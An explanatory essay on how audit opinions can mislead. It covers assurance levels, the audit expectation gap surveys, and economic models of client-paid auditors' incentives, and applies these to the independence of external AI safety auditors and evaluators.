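# Why Audit Opinions Can Mislead, and What That Means for AI Assurance

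## What an audit opinion promises, and what AI assurance is

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and signs an audit opinion, a conclusion on whether the accounts give a fair picture under the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on the opinion because they cannot go through the company's books themselves. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor (a client-paid audit), even though the auditor owes a duty to the opinion's readers. Accounting researchers have studied for decades how much this arrangement distorts opinions and which rules reduce the distortion.

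In AI assurance, an outside party likewise checks a claim about an AI system or its developer and reports the result to people who rely on the claim. The practice is too new to have much of a track record, while accounting has a long one.

### The parties and the work

Managers prepare the accounts and remain responsible for them after the audit. The auditor collects evidence and gives an opinion. A regulator, which in the United States is the PCAOB, sets rules for auditors and can examine their files afterwards. The readers are outsiders with money at stake. *AS 1000* (2024), the PCAOB's basic standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, includes shareholders, bondholders and lenders among them. The PCAOB tells auditors that their duty to investors "transcends an auditor's relationship with management", but readers rarely meet the auditor and do not see the working papers.

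*International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets the order of work in much of the world. Before starting, the auditor gets managers to accept responsibility for the accounts and for the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. Managers must also agree to hand over records and let the auditor talk to staff. The auditor then studies the business, judges where a serious error or fraud is most likely, and does most of the testing there. Finally, the auditor evaluates any misstatements the managers have not corrected and signs the opinion.

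An audit opinion addresses only material misstatements, which are those that could reasonably change a reader's economic decisions, alone or together with others. For a company with a pre-tax profit of £100 million, a common rule of thumb would put the threshold near £5 million. The auditor would then not be responsible for finding an isolated error of £1 million, but six such errors in the same direction would together be material. IFAC also tells auditors to consider the nature of a misstatement as well as its size.

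No auditor of a large company checks every transaction. Suppose the company has 10,000 sales invoices and the auditor draws 60 at random. If 5% of the invoices are false, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95^60). If 1% are false, the chance is only about 45%, and the auditor would have to draw about 300 to reach 95%. Even then, the auditor has to recognise the false invoice. IFAC lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason for doubt, and does not expect them to be experts in spotting forgeries.

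Other figures have no single right value. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad, and further testing cannot make that estimate certain. The auditor can only judge whether the managers' number is reasonable. Auditors also use professional judgement to set materiality and decide how much evidence is enough.

Auditors plan their testing around audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. It has three ingredients. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. A textbook model multiplies them:

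audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In a hypothetical audit, inherent risk is 80%, control risk is 50%, and the auditor wants audit risk of no more than 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 12.5%, so the auditor plans enough tests to keep it within that limit. IFAC permits such models but doesn't require them, and it treats the inputs as judgements rather than precise measurements.

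The formula does not include the risk that an auditor finds a misstatement and signs a clean opinion anyway. IFAC addresses that risk separately by requiring auditors to be independent of the company in both mind and appearance. Much of the debate about client-paid audits is over whether auditors can stay independent when the client controls their fee.

### The kinds of opinion

An auditor gives an unmodified, or "clean", opinion after concluding that the accounts give a true and fair view. *Description of the auditor’s responsibilities for the audit of the financial statements* (2026), from the British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, gives two grounds for a modified opinion: the accounts contain a material misstatement, or the auditor could not get enough evidence to tell. The kind of modified opinion then depends on whether the problem is pervasive, meaning that it undermines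 the accounts as a whole.

| Ground for modifying the opinion | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accounts contain misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks sufficient evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion is roughly "fair, except for this". In a disclaimer the auditor declines to give an opinion at all.

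A clean opinion can also come with a warning. If there is serious doubt about whether the company can stay in business, and the accounts describe that doubt properly, the auditor points readers to the description and leaves the opinion unmodified. Researchers call this a going-concern opinion, and they study it heavily because they can check it against later bankruptcies.

### Levels of assurance

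A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Accountants also sell services that provide less assurance, and the differences matter for AI because a developer could loosely call any of them an "audit".

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the local version of an international standard, sets the rules for checking things other than past financial figures, such as a carbon footprint. It allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts more risk. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the English and Welsh chartered accountants' institute, explains that this ordinarily means fewer or different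 tests, or smaller samples. The practitioner then words the conclusion negatively, reporting that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

Limited assurance can involve any amount of work that gives meaningful assurance but less than reasonable assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants describes "meaningful" as raising users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Because readers learn little from the term "limited assurance", ICAEW advises practitioners to describe the work in plain English in the report. It also warns that non-financial claims are often harder to check. A company's carbon figures, for example, might come from one employee's spreadsheet, with no double-entry bookkeeping behind them and no earlier audits to compare them with.

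An agreed-upon procedures engagement gives no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, the practitioner carries them out and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. Under XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400* (2021), New Zealand's version of the international standard, the practitioner must state in the report that they make no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that additional procedures might have turned up other matters. The practitioner need not be independent, as long as the report discloses this. A reader who sees an accounting firm's name and skips those statements could mistake the document for an audit.

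### What a clean opinion leaves open

Auditors look for material fraud, but a clean opinion does not certify that the company is free of fraud. The FRC warns that auditors are more likely to miss material fraud than an honest error, because people who commit fraud forge documents, collude and override controls. IFAC adds that an audit is not an official investigation and that the auditor has no power of search.

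The auditor also does not vouch for the business. A badly run company heading for trouble can publish fair accounts, and IFAC states that the opinion does not assure the company's future viability or the efficiency of its managers. British auditors study internal controls to plan their tests, but the FRC notes that they do not give an opinion on whether the controls work. American auditors sometimes give a separate opinion on that. Because of sampling and materiality, accounts with a clean opinion can still contain many wrong figures.

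If a material misstatement comes to light after an audit, IFAC does not treat the discovery as proof that the auditor broke the standards. Compliance depends on the work the auditor did and the evidence it produced. This is fair, since sampling will sometimes miss misstatements however carefully the auditor works. But an outsider who sees only the opinion and the later scandal cannot tell whether the auditor did poor work or was unlucky.

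### Comfort documents

How much a reader can learn from a clean report depends on how often the report comes out clean when the claim is true and how often it comes out clean when the claim is false. A comfort document is an attestation (a signed conclusion by an outside party about someone else's claim) that reassures readers but is almost as likely to come out clean when the claim is false as when it is true.

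In a hypothetical example, 20% of AI developers are unsafe, and a lax auditor and a strict auditor each give a clean report to 98% of the safe ones. The lax auditor also gives a clean report to 90% of the unsafe developers, and the strict auditor gives one to 30%.

| Out of 1,000 developers | Lax auditor | Strict auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, with a clean report | 784 | 784 |
| Unsafe, with a clean report | 180 | 60 |
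| Share of clean reports that go to unsafe developers | 19% | 7% |
| Developers without a clean report | 36 | 156 |
| Share of those that are unsafe | 56% | 90% |

The lax auditor's clean report lowers the reader's estimated chance of "unsafe" only from 20% to about 19%, while the strict auditor's lowers it to about 7%. In odds, the reader starts at 1 to 4 and multiplies by the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.90/0.98 (about 0.92) for the lax auditor and 0.30/0.98 (about 0.31) for the strict one. The closer that ratio is to 1, the closer the report is to being a comfort document. The lax auditor's refusals are still informative, but there are only 36 of them.

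You can't judge an auditor by how many clients it passes. The lax auditor passes 964 developers in 1,000, and the strict auditor would pass 966 if only 2% of developers were unsafe. But a developer with a clean report has a 19% chance of being unsafe in the first case and about a 0.6% chance in the second. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out independently which developers were unsafe.

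The 90% can also arise in different ways. An auditor with weak tests might find one unsafe developer in ten and report every one it finds. An auditor with good tests might find half of them but report only a fifth of those. In both cases, 90% of unsafe developers get through. Better access and tests would help the first auditor much more than the second, which doesn't report most of what it already finds.

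An audit can do good even if its report carries little information. An auditor who finds a misstatement normally asks the managers to correct it, and if they do, the auditor rightly gives a clean opinion. Some companies may also keep better books because they expect an audit. The two rates therefore have to refer to the claim as published, after any corrections. A clean report that fails the test is a poor guide for its reader, even if the audit improved the accounts.

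The worry that checking can turn into ritual owes much to *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, by the accounting professor Michael Power. Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined the financial kind, and traced it to political demands for accountability. He argued that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The auditor then examines the records and control systems instead of the activity itself. Even an honest auditor can produce a comfort document if the paperwork looks the same whether or not the activity is sound.

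Power interprets a social change and gives no figures for how often a clean report is wrong. Critics also asked what mechanism makes the effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers with a model in which the audit trail, the records that let a checker retrace what happened, shapes the organisation that keeps it.

### What AI assurance covers

AI assurance includes several kinds of work. Evaluators test a model directly, for example to see whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Reviewers examine safeguards, such as the filters meant to block dangerous requests or the security meant to prevent theft of the model. Auditors can also check whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it will test for and how it will respond. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,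 2026) uses that term for a demanding version of this work, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the claims of the most advanced developers. The paper recommends that auditors look at the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

The comparison with accounting is imperfect. Outsiders write the rules for company accounts, whereas a developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer had followed a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice as well. Accounts also describe a past year, while developers keep changing their models, so an accurate finding may become misleading "within days or weeks".

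Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. That is more than a financial audit promises, since reasonable assurance leaves room for a well-hidden fraud. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, but they acknowledge that the practice could decay into "a checkbox exercise".

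The question has become pressing because the six signatories of a White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet it with an engagement that ends in a positive opinion at reasonable assurance, or with a list of agreed-upon procedures and no opinion.

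## Surveys of what readers think an opinion means

An auditor's careful wording helps only readers who understand it. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviewed 88 survey-based articles and found similar misunderstandings in many countries. Readers often underestimate how easily an auditor can miss fraud, and they take a clean opinion as a guarantee that the company is financially healthy. Some believe that the auditor keeps the company's books. In one of the American surveys, by Bédard and colleagues in 2012, many investors thought auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they had not. But in an Australian experiment from 1998, readers understood that a review, which is a lighter check, gives less assurance than an audit.

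The audit expectation gap is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it believes they deliver. Part of the gap comes from what people want, rather than from mistakes about what auditors do. When Epstein and Geiger surveyed American investors in 1994, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about material fraud. An investor could want this while knowing that auditors don't offer it. Surveys therefore need separate questions about what auditors do and what they should do.

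### Porter's three components

Brenda Porter surveyed New Zealanders by post in 1989 and set out her model of the audit expectation gap in a doctoral thesis, *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society* (1990), and a 1993 article. She divided the gap into unreasonable expectations, deficient standards and deficient performance. Most later definitions centre on hers, according to *Audit expectation gap* (Deepal and Jayamaha, 2022).

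Porter counted a duty as reasonable if it fitted the auditor's role in society and its benefits justified its cost. Suppose the public is angry that an auditor didn't report a theft at a client. If the theft was petty, the expectation is unreasonable, because searching for every small theft would cost more than it was worth. If the theft was serious and the public could reasonably expect auditors to report it, but no rule requires them to, the standards are deficient. If a rule does require it and the auditor ignored the rule, the auditor's performance is deficient.

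Porter gave a list of 30 possible duties to respondents who included auditors, company officers, financial analysts, academics, lawyers, journalists and members of the general public. By Quick's account, deficient standards made up 50% of the gap, unreasonable expectations 34% and deficient performance 16%. On those figures, teaching every reader what they can reasonably expect would remove only about a third of the gap. Porter recommended education to correct unreasonable expectations, broader auditing standards to add the missing duties, and stricter enforcement to improve performance.

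The 16% depends on how well respondents think auditors carry out their existing duties, and respondents can't fault an auditor for a fraud that nobody has discovered. Researchers have to use company records to learn how often audit opinions are wrong.

### Repeats in other years and countries

Porter and Gowthorpe ran a longer version of the survey, covering 51 duties, in New Zealand and the United Kingdom in 1999. The gap was about the same size in both countries, but its largest part was unreasonable expectations in the UK and deficient standards in New Zealand.

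Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville (2012), in *Audit expectation-performance gap revisited*, asked respondents whether each of 55 possible duties was an existing duty of auditors, how well auditors performed it if so, and whether it ought to be a duty. By 2008 the gap had narrowed substantially in the UK and widened slightly in New Zealand, where it was nearly 40% wider than in the UK. The part due to deficient standards had shrunk in both countries, because new standards had turned some reasonable expectations into actual duties.

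Porter and colleagues attribute the British improvement to stricter monitoring of auditors and wider public discussion of auditing. That's plausible, but with only two countries they can't separate the effects of monitoring and discussion from each other, or from other differences between the countries. The longer list of duties also makes comparison with 1989 less direct.

Kumari and Ajward (2022), in *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?*, updated the model for Sri Lanka, which uses international auditing standards. They handed out 1,468 questionnaires and got back 1,025 usable ones from groups including auditors, regulators, company officers, shareholders, creditors, students and the general public. Their revised list of 49 duties reflected recent changes in auditing and ethics rules.

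| Survey | Deficient standards | Unreasonable expectations | Deficient performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porter, New Zealand (1993) | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Masoud, Libya (2017) | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Kumari and Ajward, Sri Lanka (2022) | More than half | 19% | 25% |

The Libyan figures come from Quick's review. In all three surveys, standards account for about half of the gap, which is striking for such different countries. But the split depends partly on the researchers' own judgements. Kumari and Ajward decided before anyone answered that 20 of the duties in their survey would measure performance, 15 would measure standards and 14 would measure unreasonable expectations. If they had judged more duties reasonable, some would have moved from the last group to the second, and the share due to standards would probably have gone up.

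They also found, without relying on that sorting, that auditing academics and accounting students broadly agreed with auditors about which duties auditors have. But both groups, like every other group, disagreed with auditors about how well auditors perform those duties. So respondents who know what an audit involves don't necessarily share auditors' view of their own work.

### ACCA's survey of the public

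In *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body, divided the gap differently, into three parts. The knowledge gap is what the public gets wrong about the work auditors do now. The performance gap is the difference between what auditors do and what the rules require. The evolution gap is what the public would like auditors to do beyond the present rules.

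Porter's categories don't match ACCA's exactly. Porter measures deficient performance by what respondents perceive, whereas ACCA did not survey its performance gap and relied on regulators' inspection findings. ACCA also doesn't test whether the demands in its evolution gap are reasonable, so that gap includes both demands that Porter would treat as gaps in the standards and demands she would call unreasonable.

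ACCA surveyed 11,000 members of the public, 1,000 in each of 11 countries. Asked to pick the best description of an auditor's role from four statements, 34% chose the correct one, that the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. The share was 48% in Greece and 25% in the UK, the same as random guessing would produce. However, the wrong answers were close to the right one. One was that an auditor "verifies" that the accounts contain no material mistakes. A person could choose it and still have a fair idea of what auditors do.

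Of the respondents, 35% expected auditors to always detect and report any fraud, however small. People who understood the auditor's role expected less. Among those who had picked the correct description, 46% accepted the present position, in which auditors look for material fraud but can't always find it, compared with 18% of those who thought an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts. This correlation fits the idea that ignorance causes high expectations, but people who know more about auditing may differ in other ways, such as having worked in finance.

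ACCA also found that 55% of respondents agreed there would be no company failures if auditors did their job as they should. It interprets this as a belief that following existing standards would prevent failures. ACCA didn't mention standards in the question, though, so a respondent could have had a much broader "job" in mind. When ACCA asked whether auditing should evolve to prevent company failures, 70% said yes.

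### Teaching readers about audits

Most studies of whether education narrows the gap use students. According to Quick, education reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Pierce and Kilcommins (1996) found that Irish students who had taken an auditing module or course had fewer misunderstandings about auditors' duties, their liability, the rules they work under and the audit report. Gramling and colleagues (1996) found that an auditing course changed some American students' views, but significant differences remained between the students and professional auditors.

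Researchers disagree about whether to teach auditing with accounting scandals. Siddiqui and colleagues (2009) found that audit education in Bangladesh brought students' views of audit reliability closer to auditors' views, but that adding scandals to the course created some unreasonable expectations about auditors' responsibilities. Kumari, Ajward and Dissabandara cite an earlier study by Hughes and colleagues (1998) in which discussing scandals in class reduced such expectations. The outcome may depend on whether the teacher uses a scandal to show that auditors can't catch everything or that a competent auditor would have caught it.

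It is also impractical to teach millions of shareholders about auditing. Those who did learn that a clean opinion doesn't rule out hidden fraud would rely on it less, which is useful if they relied on it too much before. But the auditor would be no more likely to catch the fraud, so the opinion would be just as likely to be a comfort document.

### Longer audit reports

A cheaper approach is to put the explanation in the audit report itself. British researchers tested this on MBA students. Hatherly and colleagues (1991) found that a longer report changed how the students saw the audit, but also raised their expectations about matters the report didn't discuss. Quick describes this as a halo effect, which might even widen the gap. Innes and colleagues (1997) found that an expanded report reduced the gap without creating new gaps, although it moved some of the students' views further from the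 auditors'.

After British auditors began using a longer report in 1993, Manson and Zaman (2001) surveyed auditors, finance directors, analysts and bankers. The new wording had made the purpose of the audit and the split of responsibilities between auditors and directors clearer, but users still didn't think it clarified the auditor's responsibility for detecting fraud. They wanted the report to give more detail about what the auditor had found, including how far the auditor had relied on internal controls and what materiality level the auditor had used.

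Gold and colleagues (2012) ran a more controlled test, which Quick describes in detail. German auditors and users of accounts read a summary of a company's financial statements together with an audit report. Some got a traditional report, and others got one that explained what an audit is and what auditors and managers are each responsible for. Auditors and users largely agreed about managers' responsibilities and about how reliable the statements were, but they disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities. The extra explanation did not narrow that disagreement, possibly because users look at whether the opinion is clean and pay little attention to the rest.

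All of these reports explained auditing in general terms. Since the 2010s, auditors of listed companies in many countries have also had to describe the most significant or difficult issues in each audit, such as the value of a business the company had bought. These issues are called key audit matters (critical audit matters in the United States). Kachelmeier and colleagues (2019) found that disclosing such a matter led readers to believe that the audit gave less assurance and that the auditor had less responsibility, which narrowed the gap.

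That helps readers if they had overestimated the assurance, because their new belief is more accurate. But the auditor's work was the same, and a disclosure that mainly lowers expectations works much like a disclaimer. Quick also warns that readers may mistake a key audit matter for a qualified opinion. Studies of whether these disclosures help investors and lenders make decisions have often found no significant effect.

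### Whether the gap is an excuse

Auditors have often explained the expectations gap by saying that the public misunderstands audits. Critics think this explanation is too convenient. In *The audit expectations gap*, Humphrey, Moizer and Turley (1992) examined how the British profession had responded to the gap over about 20 years. According to Quick, they and other critics saw self-interest in those responses and blamed the gap partly on the profession largely regulating itself. They contrasted a defensive response, in which auditors teach the public what an audit is, with a constructive one, in which auditors take on more of what the public wants.

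The same argument came up in 2018, when Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), studied the audit market. The CMA's *Appendix C to audit market study update paper* summarises the responses it received. At one extreme, respondents argued that audits might be of high quality and that the whole problem was what the public expected. These respondents included the audit firm PwC, but also Legal & General Investment Management, a large investor that does not sell audits.

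On the other side, the investment manager Sarasin & Partners and the Local Authority Pension Fund Forum argued that company law already required what the public expected, which was for accounts and audits to show whether a company's capital is protected and how much it can properly pay out to shareholders. Accounting standards don't require enough detail to show this, and auditors check the accounts against those standards. One of these respondents called the expectation gap a "red herring". If they are right, some of what auditors describe as public ignorance is a correct reading of the law. The Forum and the Financial Reporting Council each hired a senior barrister for an opinion on the point. The CMA did not settle it, but found it unsatisfactory that such a basic question was still in dispute. It added that even under the existing standards, a good audit should challenge managers' assumptions.

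ACCA concedes that some in the profession may have used public ignorance to resist change, but it writes that the knowledge gap does not "explain or excuse the performance gap". ACCA (2019) also argued in its magazine that the performance gap was already narrowing, although the public might not realise it. It cited inspectors' findings from 2014 to 2017, which improved in every common problem area except the audit of corporate groups. ACCA denies that the public must understand audits before anyone can discuss giving auditors new duties. But it also says that the knowledge and performance gaps should be addressed "before taking action on evolution", which a critic could fairly call a reason for delay.

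The surveys partly support the critics. In the three surveys in the table, unreasonable expectations account for between 19% and 36% of the gap, so misunderstanding explains some of it but not most. Ruhnke and Schmidt (2014) found that even German auditors were not completely familiar with the concept of reasonable assurance. However, unreasonable expectations were the largest component of the gap in the UK in 1999, and each of these splits depends on a judgement about which expectations are reasonable. Auditors and their critics disagree about that judgement, so the percentages can't settle their dispute.

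### Limits of the surveys

Respondents usually rate a list of duties that researchers have written. A person who had never thought about whether auditors should examine a company's non-financial controls may well say yes when asked. Quick points out that participants can easily guess what a survey is about, which increases the risk of biased answers. Respondents also don't have to pay for the extra duties they ask for. In ACCA's survey, 70% wanted auditing to evolve to prevent company failures, but only about a third chose a small increase in audit fees to pay for the changes they wanted.

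People's survey answers about audits may also have little to do with their financial decisions. Most members of the public never read an audit opinion, as the CMA observed elsewhere in its study, so their mistaken beliefs may never affect an investment. Professional lenders and analysts do read opinions, but they also have other information about the company. Among the studies in Quick's review, Noghondari and Foong (2009) came closest to linking beliefs with decisions. They found that Iranian bank loan officers whose views of auditing differed more from auditors' also made worse lending decisions. Officers who knew more accounting had views closer to auditors', but more experienced officers did not. Misreading an opinion could lead to bad loans, or officers who know less accounting could simply be worse at both understanding audits and making loans.

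There seems to be no equivalent of Porter's survey yet for people who read AI audits, safety certificates or labels.

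## Economic models of an auditor paid by the client

Surveys show what readers expect of auditors, but not what an auditor does after finding a misstatement that the client doesn't want to correct. Economists have modelled that choice by asking when the auditor would profit from staying silent. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In that paper and a companion paper the same year, DeAngelo's argument about client payment concerns whether an auditor will report a breach it has discovered.

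### Quasi-rents

Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that the argument rests on a learning curve. Later audits cost less than the first because the auditor already knows the client's business. Suppose the first audit of a company costs $6 million and each later one costs $4 million. A rival would have to learn the business from scratch, and switching would disrupt the client, so the incumbent can charge $5 million a year and keep the job. An auditor who expects to stay for four more years can expect to earn $4 million above its costs. This future profit, which the auditor loses if dismissed, is called a quasi-rent.

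The auditor may still earn only a normal profit overall, because rival firms foresee the later profits and bid for them. In this example they would cut the first-year fee to $2 million, which is $4 million below cost, and the winner would break even over the five years. Setting the first fee below cost is called low-balling. By the second year the auditor has taken that loss and cannot undo it. The $4 million still to come depends on keeping the client, so managers can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to switch firms. If the fee only covered the auditor's costs each year, the auditor would lose no profit by being dismissed.

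DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to resist pressure from any one of them. An auditor that hides one client's misstatement may lose all the others if the truth comes out, because nobody would trust its opinions anymore. The quasi-rents from those clients therefore work as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. A large firm has more to lose than a small one, so DeAngelo predicted that large firms would be more independent.

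### When reporting pays

A simplified condition puts the two sides together. An auditor has found a material misstatement, and the managers refuse to correct it. The auditor reports it if

p(L + R) > dq

The left side is the expected cost of silence, where p is the chance that the silence is discovered, L is the resulting liability and penalties, and R is the quasi-rents the auditor would lose on its other clients. The right side is the expected cost of reporting, where d is the chance that the auditor loses this client by reporting and q is the quasi-rent from this client.

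Suppose an auditor finds a misstatement at one client and has five other clients. Each of the six provides a quasi-rent of $10 million. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 5% chance of exposure, which would bring $20 million in penalties and the loss of the other five clients. If the auditor reports the misstatement, there is a 50% chance of losing the client. Silence has an expected cost of 0.05 × (20 + 50), or $3.5 million, which is less than the expected cost of reporting, 0.5 × 10, or $5 million. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

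| Change from the starting case | Expected cost of silence ($m) | Expected cost of reporting ($m) | What pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 | 5 | Silence |
| 20 other clients instead of five | 11 | 5 | Reporting |
| Chance of exposure 10% instead of 5% | 7 | 5 | Reporting |
| Penalties of $60 million instead of $20 million | 5.5 | 5 | Reporting |
| Chance of losing the client 20% instead of 50% | 3.5 | 2 | Reporting |
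| Every quasi-rent $4 million instead of $10 million | 2 | 2 | Neither |

Several reforms correspond to rows of the table. Inspection, in which a regulator examines the auditor's files, raises p. Heavier legal liability raises L, and having someone other than the client's managers appoint the auditor lowers d. Raising p is especially effective because p multiplies everything else on the left. Doubling the chance of exposure doubles the cost of silence, whereas tripling the penalties raises it by only 57%.

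Rotation, a rule that the audit partner or the whole firm must change after a set number of years, is less straightforward. It cuts the quasi-rent from the client in question, since the auditor has fewer years left to earn it, but it cuts the quasi-rents from the other clients too. If the auditor has n other clients, each with the same quasi-rent q, then R = nq. Dividing both sides by q gives

p(L/q + n) > d

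Now q appears only in the denominator, under L. Rotation helps in this model by making a fixed penalty larger relative to the value of a client. If there is no penalty (L = 0), q drops out and rotation has no effect. An auditor with five other clients would then gain from reporting only if the chance of exposure were above 10%, whether each client was worth $10 million or $4 million.

The condition assumes that all clients are the same size, and the prediction about large firms depends on that assumption. Suppose the auditor with 20 other clients finds the misstatement at a giant client with a quasi-rent of $50 million. Reporting it now has an expected cost of $25 million, compared with $11 million for staying silent. The auditor's independence therefore depends on how evenly its income is spread across clients, as well as on how many clients it has.

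The condition also leaves out what other clients think of a strict auditor. *Contagious Deregulation*, a study of grant audits, found that auditors competed by being lenient after a reform reduced demand for their services, and that giving a negative audit was costly to the auditor.

Simunic and Stein doubted several of DeAngelo's assumptions. Nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and a 1984 study of Australian fees had found no low-balling. They also thought it extreme to assume that an exposed auditor loses every other client. If only a fifth of those clients left, the auditor with 20 other clients would face an expected cost of 0.05 × ($20 million + $40 million), or $3 million, and would keep quiet.

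Simunic and Stein's most important objection concerns L, because an auditor who knowingly hides a material error commits fraud and can go to prison or lose the licence to practise. They argued that such penalties probably outweigh any concern with rents, so large and small firms would be equally unlikely to lie outright. That is plausible for a forged invoice but less so for a bank's estimate of its bad loans, where an auditor can defend a wide range of figures. If the estimate later proves wrong, a court will find it hard to show that the auditor knew, so both p and L are small. The model suggests that client pressure does the most damage to judgements of this kind.

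### Whether reputation is enough

On one view, audit quality depends mostly on auditors' concern for their reputations, and regulators should mainly support that concern. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) bases a theory of private quality assurance on quasi-rents, with diversified fee income as the key element.

The case for reputation begins with readers of accounts who protect themselves. Simunic and Stein give the example of an owner who wants to sell half of a company. The company is worth $100,000 if its accounts are right and $80,000 if they are wrong, and the buyer puts the chance of error at 30%. Half of the expected value is $47,000, but only a dishonest owner would accept that price, so a careful buyer offers $40,000. If an honest owner has the company hire a credible auditor for $3,000, and a clean opinion lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance of error to 10%, the buyer will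 pay up to $47,500 after allowing for the fee. Honest owners therefore want credible auditors, and auditors can profit from being credible.

This works only if readers mark down accounts that lack a credible opinion. Professional lenders may do that, but many members of the public don't know what an opinion covers. Readers also have to notice when an auditor's work deteriorates. In another of Simunic and Stein's examples, a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the accounts contain an error and believes the auditor's tests catch 99% of errors. After a clean opinion, the reader puts the chance of error at 1%. If the auditor has quietly run weaker tests that catch only 90%, the opinion looks the same, but the true chance is 9%.

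Lawsuits don't solve this problem. Courts judge an auditor against the work that the particular audit required, so Simunic and Stein expected rigorous and less rigorous auditors to lose lawsuits at about the same rate. A reader could learn something from an unusual rise in one audit firm's rate, but only after some clients' accounts had already failed.

An auditor also has to earn enough profit to make its reputation worth protecting. If many equally reputable firms compete for the same clients, fees fall towards cost and the auditor has less to lose. A regulator who brings in more competitors to lower fees could therefore weaken the incentive that reputation provides.

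Finally, the firm's losses have to matter to the person who signs. A partner who depends on one large client may lose most of their income by reporting a problem, while colleagues elsewhere bear most of the losses if a failure to report is exposed. In the condition, q falls on the partner and R falls on the firm. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, had a great deal of business to lose and lost nearly all of it after the Enron scandal.

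### An AI evaluator with few clients

An organisation that tests the most capable AI models has very few possible clients. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely control what evaluators test, who pays and what becomes public. Even an evaluator hired by all six companies in the White House accord would have only five other clients if it found a problem at one. With the starting numbers above, it would make more money by staying silent about the problem.

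An evaluator with three clients has only two others to lose if its silence is exposed, so the expected cost of silence is $2 million, against $5 million for reporting. If readers can't sue the evaluator and no regulator can fine it, L is zero, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 25% before reporting cost less than silence.

Developers can also punish an evaluator without changing its fee. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator funded entirely by donations has no client income to lose, but it can't do deep testing without access, so its q is the value of being able to continue its work.

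A critical report may also drive away other developers. Suppose the evaluator has a 50% chance of losing the client it criticizes, as before, and a 10% chance of losing each of its five other clients. The expected cost of reporting doubles, from $5 million to $10 million. R may also be smaller than in accounting. A company leaves a disgraced auditor because its investors no longer trust the auditor's opinions. A developer would have a similar reason to leave a disgraced evaluator only if its customers, insurers or regulators stopped accepting the evaluator's reports.

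Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to work for businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, because the risks depend on how people use a model. Having more clients would also help by spreading the evaluators' income. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. A firm like Accenture gets much more of its business from other work than a specialist evaluator does, but this is a safeguard only if its other clients would leave over a misleading AI evaluation.

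Another approach is to have someone other than the developer appoint the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors' independence on a scale that starts at self-review. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in the middle because the audited organisation pays for them. At the top, someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access. Without those rights, a developer that couldn't dismiss an auditor could still deny it access.

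### Certifiers who choose how much to reveal

Unlike auditors, who work within a fixed form of opinion, some certifiers design their own certificates. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

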